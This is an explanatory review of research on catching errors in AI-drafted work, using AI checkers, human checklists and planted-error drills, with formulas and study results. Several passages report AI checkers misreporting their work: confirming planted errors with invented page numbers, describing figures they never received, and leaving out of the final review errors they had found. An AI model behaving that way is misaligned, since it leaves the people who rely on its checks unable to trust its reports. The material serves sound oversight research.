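An AI checker is most useful if it fails on different cases from the system that wrote the draft. The share of errors that get through is:

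errors that get through = writer's error rate × share of those errors that the checker misses

Suppose a drafting model gets 5% of doses wrong and a checking model misses 20% of wrong doses in general. If the checker also misses 20% of the drafting model's mistakes, 1% of all doses will be wrong and unnoticed. If the two models are similar and the checker misses 60% of those mistakes, 3% of all doses will be wrong and unnoticed.

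*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. A more accurate checker may therefore share more of an accurate writer's mistakes.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

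*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked work against written criteria, and the sets of items they got wrong overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding. The two results are compatible because the Colombian figure describes which wrong option models choose when they fail, while the overlap describes how often they fail on the same item. The overlap matters more for a yes-or-no checklist, and its low level is a reason to use a checker from a different developer.

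A checker that misses many errors may tend to make the same errors as the writer, or it may accept mistakes from any writer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these two explanations for questions about medical images by comparing how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models. A clinic could make the same comparison before choosing a checker.

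*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that omissions were the hardest flaws for both people and models to detect in chains of reasoning. Models detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so the finding about people may not extend to patient messages.

### An assistant that answers a court's checklist

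When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, attorneys spend about four minutes per debt case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

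An assistant built on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, judges each requirement and cites its evidence. The model first extracts quotes and tables from the filings. Ordinary text-matching software searches the original documents for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining evidence to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". The text matching removes invented quotes, but a real quote can still fail to support the recommendation.

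The researchers randomly divided 66 law students into two groups and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups worked through the same list of seven requirements, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms, and the average time per requirement fell by 25.9%.

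| Kind of defect | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Requires an amended filing | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

Students with the assistant caught nine of the most serious defects, compared with eight for those without it. Adding up the reported figures for each requirement gives totals for the whole study. Students without the assistant missed 22 of 89 unmet requirements and those with it missed 14. False alarms fell from about 140 to about 75, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Detection improved most when students checked whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. They caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant instead of 11, but also raised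 slightly more false alarms.

Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where unaided students had judged correctly. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students working with it were more accurate than the assistant alone on six, but by one to three points, which could be due to chance. The human check therefore added little measurable accuracy, though it kept the decision with a person.

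Both groups had the checklist, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding AI answers to it. Worledge and colleagues suspect that the checklist helped the students without AI answers, since the court does not normally use one. When time ran out, the software marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which may have added misses in that group because it was slower. The students checked the plaintiffs' filings rather than AI drafts, so the study did not test whether an AI writer and an AI checker make the same errors.

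### Source passages and AI explanations

The court study had no group that saw the quotes without the recommendations, so it can't show which of them helped. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two, because it compares source PDFs, retrieved passages and AI explanations. Its 162 participants each judged 15 AI-generated answers about three science news articles, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

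Average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the explanation group accepted far more answers. With d as the detection rate and f as the false alarm rate:

accuracy = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − d)

Solving these equations for each group gives the estimates in the last two columns.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | False alarms (estimate) |
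|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

People who read explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers but rarely rejected a right one. Overall accuracy would make this problem even harder to see in a clinic where errors are rare. If 5% of answers were wrong and these rates stayed the same, the explanation group would be 95% accurate and the passage group 84%, even though the explanation group would miss three times as many errors.

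However, the explanations were biased because the researchers' prompt told the model to justify each answer, although participants were told that a different AI would check it. Even so, the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A model instructed to look for faults might do less harm. The passage group may have raised false alarms because those participants could not open the article when the passages left a question unresolved. This would matter most for answers that summarise a whole article.

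Software that shows the physician the chart entry for each dose should therefore leave out any verdict on whether the two match.

### AI systems that check without a person

If a person only confirms an AI system's answers, the result depends on how well the system checks. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report an autumn 2024 test of how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks extracted data. A researcher had extracted information from ten documents into a table for a literature review. The team deliberately added errors to the table and asked the model to compare it carefully with the sources.

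The model caught two of 39 errors. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also confirmed entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong column or source, and cited page numbers for them. It confirmed three of the four random sentences the researchers had inserted, and gave false page numbers for two. A page number is therefore useful evidence only if a person or separate software checks the page.

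The test covered one model and ten documents, and the team deliberately used a simple method, giving the model five documents per prompt. Checking one entry at a time might have worked better. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with a newer model.

Asking a model for specific checks can help it catch more errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. The two reviewing models, Pixtral-Large from November 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from early 2025, caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to compare the abstract's numbers with the tables and the claims about figures with the images. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had not received.

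Newer models have done much better in similar tests of manuscript review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and compared a one-sentence request for a review with 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table gives detection rates for the 15 astrophysics papers.

| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
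|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

Detailed instructions helped most where the short prompt had worked worst and barely affected the best model. Most systems in the study had false alarm rates below 10%.

The way a system carried out its instructions affected how many errors about cited papers it caught. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the cited papers and caught 46.7% of such errors in the astrophysics papers. A coding agent with the same instructions, for which retrieval was optional, caught 26.7%. Skepthical also combines models from several developers, which may explain part of its lead. It had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature better.

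*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a further test, using models available between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Running the same model three times found no more errors, but pooling all the systems raised the total to 93, which again favours using a checker that differs from the writer. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't identify a planted error were right, so a person might have a long list to work through.

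Results also vary with the system and the kind of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system, which ran on a small model with eight billion parameters, caught 27% of the errors. Some of the errors it missed appeared in its working log but not in its final review.

### Items that an AI system writes

Software can generate checklist items in several ways. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, describe five:

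- Derive questions directly from the task.
- Contrast good and bad responses to the task.
- Generalise from reviewers' comments.
- Break down criteria that experts have set.
- Extract criteria from people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate examples.

The first two produce a new list for each task, and the others produce one list for many outputs. The software can also have a model answer the items. In a test on 100 pairs of responses, GPT-5 mini wrote the items and GPT-5 answered them. When the items were derived directly from the task, the response that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. The response people prefer is not always the correct one, and both models came from OpenAI, so any errors they shared would not have shown up as disagreement.

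Generated checklist items don't always improve an AI system's judgments. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists by six methods and tested them with eight evaluating models. Using a checklist only where a model's repeated judgments were inconsistent made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and method when the models chose the better of two responses. It made no significant difference in any combination when they scored a single response from 1 to 5. No method of writing items was best in every case.

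The human scores were an unreliable standard, because the experts who rated responses from 1 to 5 agreed only modestly with one another. Many items that lowered a model's agreement with those scores resembled items people had written. Furuhashi and colleagues also compared 274 human-written and generated items and found that more than half had a counterpart in the other set. Items only in the human lists tended to concern format, while those only in the generated lists often covered considerations the task had not stated. Generated items could therefore make a checklist more complete, but the study did not have people use them to find errors.

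### Items that people and models answer differently

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, compared experts with five models on a 21-item list for judging how fully a study reports its methods. One item asked whether authors had reported the number of cases per class for all the statistical models they tested. The AI models often answered yes after finding the numbers for some of them, while the experts answered no. Vague items caused similar trouble. Asked whether a paper gave information about the distribution of its variables, the models accepted basic descriptive statistics, but the experts wanted evidence that the authors had tested their assumptions.

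The researchers split items that mixed partial and complete reporting, made others more concrete and removed four. Agreement among the five models and the human rater rose from 0.41 to about 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Removing difficult items would have raised agreement by itself, so the gain can't all be due to better wording.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, models also treated partial evidence as enough, which leads to missed errors. Sometimes they instead added requirements that the item did not contain, which leads to false alarms. A physician who confirms AI answers should therefore be especially wary of a yes to an item containing "each" or "all", such as the one about test results, because the software may have found only some of the results in the chart.

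### Checklists learned from past reviews

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a model to build a checklist from what earlier reviewers noticed. They estimate that a single reviewer at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 raised only about 6% of the issues that a much larger group would have raised. Whether a paper is accepted can therefore depend on who happens to review it.

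The study's software splits old reviews into separate claims, keeps those that a reader can check against the paper, and groups similar ones into checklist items. Very broad items apply to almost any paper and very narrow ones rarely recur, so the software chooses the level of detail at which two reviews of the same paper overlap most, after subtracting the overlap between reviews of different papers. For both conferences in the study, the best level tested had 100 items.

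A shared list can make reviewers more consistent and still mislead them all in the same direction. Liu and colleagues measure error against the average score that a large group without the list would give:

error = variance of the committee's average score + (shift caused by the list)²

Adding reviewers reduces the variance but not the shift, so a list helps small committees most. With three reviewers, the learned list reduced error by 58% for NeurIPS papers and 21% for papers from a second conference, ICLR. Committees without a list caught up at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR. All of these results come from simulated reviewers, which were AI agents that the researchers designed to notice only a limited range of issues.

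In a much smaller human test, twenty people each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with the 100-item list filled in by an AI model and the other without a list. With the list, they ordered 22% of pairs differently from the conference's own ranking. Without it, they ordered 48% differently, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The list may have helped them judge quality, or it may have shown them what NeurIPS reviewers usually care about. The experiment did not test whether participants would have noticed a wrong answer in the completed list.

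## How to write and test checklist items that make reviewers look

The share of errors a checklist catches depends on which errors its items cover, whether reviewers carry out those items, and the chance that doing so reveals the error. A simple formula combines these three factors and shows which changes to a list are worth making.

### What a list adds to unaided reading

Let c be coverage and e execution. Let s be the share of errors that reviewers detect when they carry out the item that addresses them, and b the share they would catch without a list. The detection rate D is then:

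D = c·e·s + (1 − c·e)·b

The first part covers errors a reviewer meets while carrying out an item. The second covers the rest, which the reviewer catches only as often as in ordinary reading. The numbers below are invented for illustration and use s = 0.7 and b = 0.3 throughout.

| List | Coverage | Execution | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% |
| Short | 0.80 | 0.6 | 49% |
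| Long | 0.95 | 0.4 | 45% |
| Short, carried out more often | 0.80 | 0.9 | 59% |

Reviewers catch fewer errors with the long list than with the short one, even though it covers more, because they skip more of it. They would have to carry out just over 50% of its checks, up from 40%, to catch as many errors as they do with the short list.

Rearranging the formula gives the list's contribution by itself:

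D − b = c·e·(s − b)

A checklist item adds nothing if reviewers would notice the error without it, or if they couldn't recognise the error even when looking straight at it. The most useful items cover errors that reviewers overlook in ordinary reading but recognise at once when prompted to look.

The formula assumes that reviewers are as likely to carry out an item when the draft is wrong as when it is right, that s and b are the same for every kind of error, and that all errors matter equally. It ignores false alarms. Its most doubtful assumption is that a list leaves the rest of a reviewer's reading as good as before, since people with a list may stop looking once they reach the end of it. If b′ is the detection rate for errors that no item names, then:

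D = c·e·s + c·(1 − e)·b + (1 − c)·b′

If b′ drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the short list catches 45% of errors instead of 49%. A list with poor coverage loses much more. With c at 0.5, detection falls from 42% to 32%, barely better than having no list. If reviewers stopped noticing unlisted errors altogether, detection would fall to 27%, worse than having no list.

Nobody seems to have measured b′ for a checklist on AI output. The nearest evidence is somewhat reassuring. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Spadini and others in which code reviewers saw a comment pointing out one bug. The comment did not make them overlook other kinds of bug, and it reminded them of a kind they don't usually look for. But finishing a checklist might make reviewers feel they have completed the review, which a single comment does not.

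### Items that leave something to inspect

In the table, improving execution helps more than extending coverage, and the form of an item can affect execution. "Dose checked" is an attestation item. "Write the current dose from the chart and the dose in the draft" is an evidence item, which the physician can't complete honestly without finding both numbers. A clinic could audit 50 such entries in an afternoon, but it would learn almost nothing from 50 ticks.

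Evidence items take longer to complete. If writing down what she found adds 20 seconds to each of three items per draft, a physician with 30 drafts a day spends an extra half hour. Under the formula, this could backfire, because execution may fall if the clinic allows no time for the writing.

People can also fill in evidence items mechanically. A hurried physician can copy the draft's dose into both boxes. If the draft is right, her entry will be right too, so auditing only correct drafts would not reveal the copying. The checklist could require something that appears in the chart but not in the draft, such as the date of the latest prescription, or the software could hide the draft until she has entered the chart's dose. Both remedies are plausible but seem to be untested.

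People rejected fewer AI suggestions when they had to supply a correct figure for each rejection, so an evidence item should require the same writing whether the draft is right or wrong. The answer should also affect what happens next. In the radiotherapy hazard test, one therapist pointed out every error aloud and still approved every scan. Software that compares the two doses and holds the message if they differ would not depend on the physician remembering to act.

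No published experiment seems to have compared ticking a box with writing down a value among people reviewing AI output. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested something similar on AI reviewers, which had to copy out a key value for the alternative they recommended. Over 288 spatial tasks, one model's exact matches with the best answer fell from 23 to 17, while another's rose from 24 to 34. The second model's compliance rate fell from 99.0% to 94.4%, and 38 of its answers on the longer form were in a format the software couldn't read. Language models don't skip checks for the reasons a tired physician does, so these results are weak evidence of whether people would look, but they are a reason to test a longer form before assuming it helps.

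### A weak list rewritten

A clinic's first checklist for AI-drafted replies might look like the left-hand column below. A physician could tick every item in good faith after reading a fluent draft once.

| Weak item | Rewritten item |
|---|---|
| Patient's message read | Before opening the draft, write down each symptom and question in the patient's message, and anything you need to ask before giving advice. |
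| Draft complete | Next to each of those notes, copy the words in the draft that deal with it, or write "missing". |
| Facts checked | For each medicine, write the current dose from the chart and the dose in the draft. |
| Results verified | For each test result in the draft, write the value and date from the chart. |
| Advice appropriate | Write the most serious condition that would fit the message, and what the draft tells the patient to do about it. |
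| Safe to send | Write down anything else that is wrong with the draft, or "nothing found". |

For the 32-year-old with constant nausea, the physician might note "nauseous all the time" and "could she be pregnant?" before seeing the draft. The draft contains diet advice but no question about pregnancy, so the physician writes "missing" at the second item. If the draft mentions no dose or test result, the physician skips the third and fourth items.

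The first two items deal with omissions, and they work only because they start from the patient's message. A reviewer who starts from the draft sees only what it contains. Omissions get two items because the drafts in the Dartmouth research often lacked questions. Lee et al. (2025) also found that AI replies to primary care messages were limited in gathering and delivering appropriate information.

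A hospital in Brescia is trying software that checks in the same direction. In *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026) plan to record physicians' discharge conversations with patients and have an AI system compare each transcript with the written discharge report, then list omissions and contradictions for the physician. Recruitment began in May 2026, and the published protocol has no results.

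The rewritten list also has weaknesses. A physician who doesn't think of pregnancy won't write it down, however carefully she follows the first item. The clinic could add an item about pregnancy that appears only when a message mentions nausea, but somebody has to foresee each such case. Writing notes before opening the draft also uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save. The notes might be three words long for a prescription renewal, but for a complicated message they may amount to most of the reply.

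The fifth item doesn't require a warning in the draft, because clinicians disagree about how often contingency plans help patients, and "nothing needed" can be a considered answer.

### How well evidence supports the usual rules

Much advice on checklists comes from seeing how they fail. *More Than a Tick Box* (Burian, Clebone and colleagues, 2018) lists poor design, inadequate training, duplication of other safety checks and poor fit with the workflow among the reported problems with medical checklists. Experiments support some of the usual drafting rules better than others, and nearly all of that evidence comes from work other than reviewing AI outputs.

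Access to the source has the best support. Clinicians corrected more of their diagnoses with a list when they could examine the simulated patient again, and not when they relied on memory. Court and colleagues showed what happens without a usable standard of comparison, when physicists who measured safety margins by hand flagged many correct ones. There is also a theoretical reason to put the source close by. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error that is present rises with time, but ever more slowly:

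s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is the mathematical constant, not execution, V is the time spent, and κ is the average time it takes to find the error. If finding a wrong dose takes two minutes on average because the chart is in another program, a physician who spends one minute will catch 39% of wrong doses. If the chart entry is next to the draft and finding the error takes half a minute on average, the physician will catch 86% in the same time. These times are invented, and the model assumes steady attention, which real reviewers may not have.

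The evidence for specific wording is mixed. Naming six findings helped cardiology residents far more than telling them to check, but Braz and colleagues found that specific security questions had no measurable added benefit once developers knew they were looking for security flaws. An item should at least name the kind of error and where to look. It also has to make sense without a manual. In Nealon and colleagues' radiotherapy checklist study, only 60% of the first group of participants and 29% of the second had gone through all the training materials.

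The closest evidence on how to order checklist items comes from the order of files in code review. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 developers review five short files, with one planted bug in the first file and a different one in the last. The researchers swapped these two files for some participants. The odds of finding one of the bugs, a discount rule that left out some customers, were 64% lower when its file came last. Position made no difference to finding the other bug, a missing "break" command. Participants also spent different amounts of time looking at the first and last files.

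*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger observational study, traced which files in 330,343 real code changes later needed bug fixes. Of the files in first position, 56.7% did, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Position may not explain even this small difference, because only large changes have a thirtieth file and alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file last. Putting the most dangerous item first is still sensible, because it takes no extra work.

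Separate, indirect evidence supports asking for the physician's own notes before she sees the draft. People who had to choose a meal ingredient before seeing an AI's advice followed wrong advice less often. Nobody appears to have tested this order in a checklist.

The advice to keep checklists short comes mainly from practice. Staff complain about long lists, but the few studies measuring whether longer lists reduce attention to each item are inconclusive. Rahman and colleagues found that each extra file in a code change lowered the odds of a reviewer commenting on any given file by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%. However, files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, and changes with around ten files had lower bug rates than very small ones. The study therefore supports the idea that reviewers pay less attention to each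 item when there are more of them, but it doesn't support a specific limit on the number of items.

There is a good argument for leaving space on a checklist for problems its items don't cover, though the practice is untested. The physicists in Court's study could write down anything that concerned them, and they reported problems that the researchers had not planted, including an artificial hip that the dose calculation did not account for. A form with only yes-or-no items would have had no place for these reports. Clinics can also use them to find items missing from their checklists.

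### Finding items through failure analysis

People who write a list from memory tend to include the errors they remember best. Failure modes and effects analysis is more systematic. A team maps the process step by step and scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores to get the failure's risk priority number.

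Nealon and colleagues used such scores to choose the errors for their hazard test. A wrong prescription scored 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detectability:

9 × 6 × 3 = 162

A scan that cut off part of the patient scored 6, 4 and 8, which multiply to 192. It ranked higher despite being less severe and less common, because the team expected people to miss it.

For patient messages, a wrong dose might score 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 and a missing question about pregnancy 8 × 5 × 8 = 320 (these scores are invented). The team would then write an item for the missing question first. For each high-ranking failure, the team has to decide what the reviewer should compare with what, and whether software could prevent the failure and make the item unnecessary.

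The detectability score corresponds roughly to b in the formula, since errors that are hard to detect have a low b. It doesn't measure s, the chance of detection when someone deliberately looks. Incorrect safety margins would score badly for detectability, but an item about them would mostly have produced false alarms. A team using this method to write a checklist therefore also needs to ask whether a reviewer could recognise each failure if told where to look.

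The scores are also guesses. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* calls the method inherently subjective because it reflects the team's experience and bias. The team had rated the selection of the wrong lymph nodes as easy to detect, with a score of 2, but two of the first four residents in the hazard test missed it. The error's risk priority number was only 40, so a team that wrote checklist items strictly from the top of the ranking could have left it out.

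Language models can help extend the list of failures. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had staff question four models about radiotherapy software that earlier teams had analysed. The models produced 190 suggestions, and 79 new failures remained after the team removed duplicate, vague and irrelevant ones. Experts gave only three of these a risk priority number above 125, the threshold an earlier study had used for high risk. The models scored the failures much higher, with an average of 110 against the experts' 36, so a clinic shouldn't let a model do the ranking.

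An extra checklist item can't fix any of those three failures, because a person who skips the review also skips the checklist. In the first, which scored 360, a user assumes that the software has already done the quality checks and skips them. In the second, staff leave the responsibility to someone else without saying so. In the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines of organs and tumours. The clinic has to name a reviewer and hold the output until that person has finished.

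The team can use records of real errors to correct its guesses. In the Brescia study, clinicians will sort every error they notice in the AI-written discharge documents into categories such as factual errors, omissions, inventions and contradictions of the source, and rate its severity. After a few hundred documents, a log like this shows how often clinicians notice each kind of error, but not how often they miss it.

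### Reliance drills

Planted errors can measure what clinicians overlook. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting them in everyday work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly impairs an AI system's output and observes whether the user notices. The researchers compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The organisation chooses what kind of mistake to introduce, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and helps anyone who missed the mistake.

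One of their examples is AI-drafted email to patients. About one draft in a thousand would be a drill containing a small but important medical mistake. The system would stop these drafts from reaching patients, and anyone who tried to send one would be told immediately. Doctors could suspend drills when a reply was urgent.

A person or a language model can write the mistakes. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to mislead the user about a heart examination, and it gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. Using a model is quick, but someone would have to confirm that each draft contains the intended error and no others.

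Drills have drawbacks even when no patient is at risk. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious, distrust correct output or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They suggest debriefing people after each drill and keeping drills out of live work where a mistake could be catastrophic. They have designed a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether one or two drills with feedback reduce overreliance, but they have no results yet.

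The proposal aims to identify people who rely on AI too much, but its technique can also test a checklist. The clinic would randomly assign physicians to work with or without the list and compare how many planted errors each group catches, how many sound drafts it wrongly changes and how long it takes. As in the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, physicians without the list should still know which kinds of error matter. Some planted errors should be of kinds that no item mentions, to provide the missing measurement of b′.

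Nealon and colleagues plan to give new users of the radiotherapy software test plans with planted errors. If a user misses any, the team will provide more training and add any missing items to the checklist. Adding an item makes sense if the list didn't cover the error. If the user skipped an item that did cover it, another item would lengthen the list and might lower execution again.

### How many planted errors a test needs

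Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a list raises detection from 60% to 80%. With the usual standards, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size, the number of planted errors needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 82, so about 80 is a fair figure. The checklist trials in radiotherapy had 30 or 40 per group. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as from 60% to 70%, takes about 350 errors in each group.

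These figures assume that each error is an independent test. Errors seen by the same physician are not independent, because careful physicians catch more than hurried ones. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each physician sees and ρ measures how similar one physician's results are. The table uses a ρ of 0.1, again for illustration.

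| Errors per reviewer | Multiplier | Errors per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 104 | 26 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 136 | 17 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 200 | 13 |

If each physician gets eight planted errors, the clinic needs 34 physicians. A physician who reviews 30 drafts a day, with one error planted per thousand drafts, would see one about every 33 working days, so the test would take about 270 working days. Planting one per hundred drafts would shorten the test to 27 days, but physicians might start to expect errors and check more carefully. Lijo found a strong effect of this kind in AI reviewers. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. It missed none when given the true rate. People may react less sharply, but a clinic should treat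 detection rates measured with frequent planted errors as an upper estimate of the usual rate.

The variety of errors matters as well as their number. If all 136 are copies of the same four flawed drafts, the result may not hold for other errors.

A single clinic may be unable to run such a comparison, but it can still estimate its current detection rate. By the calculation Pelizzari and colleagues use for their own study, 100 observations are enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, and 200 to within about 7. That is precise enough to show that reviewers miss about half of the wrong doses, but not to show that a new item has improved detection slightly.

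### When to drop an item

Burian and colleagues cover retiring a checklist as well as designing and using it. Individual items also need to be retired, or the list will get longer with each incident.

If a checklist item hasn't found an error in a year, the error may no longer occur, or reviewers may have stopped checking for it. Planting errors can help show which. If physicians catch planted wrong doses and an independent audit finds no real ones, the doses in the drafts are probably correct. If physicians miss the planted doses, the clinic should find out why before concluding anything about the drafts. If physicians without the item catch as many planted errors as those with it, the item adds nothing and the clinic can remove it.

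Lijo's approach of weighing checking time against the cost of an error can also help with this decision. An item that takes t minutes is worth its time if:

q × (s − b) × (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing a caught one) > t

Here q is the share of drafts with the error, and times are in minutes. Suppose an item takes half a minute to check and raises detection by 40 percentage points, and that fixing the error takes ten minutes if it is caught and ten hours if it is missed. The item then saves time on average if more than about 0.2% of drafts contain the error. For an error that could injure someone, minutes are a poor measure of the harm, and the threshold should be far lower.

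Showing that the true error rate is below such a threshold requires comparing many drafts with the chart. If an audit finds no errors, the number of drafts needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.2% requires about 1,500 drafts.

The clinic should remove some items even though the errors they target still occur. If software can reliably compare every dose with the chart, the physician only needs to see the mismatches. If reviewers can't make a comparison accurately, as with the radiotherapy margins, the clinic should replace the item with a better tool or a different reviewer, rather than just delete it and leave the error unchecked.

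An audit applies only to the system that wrote the drafts. When the vendor replaces the model, the error rate may rise or fall, so the clinic has to restore the items it dropped because of the old audit and start counting errors again.
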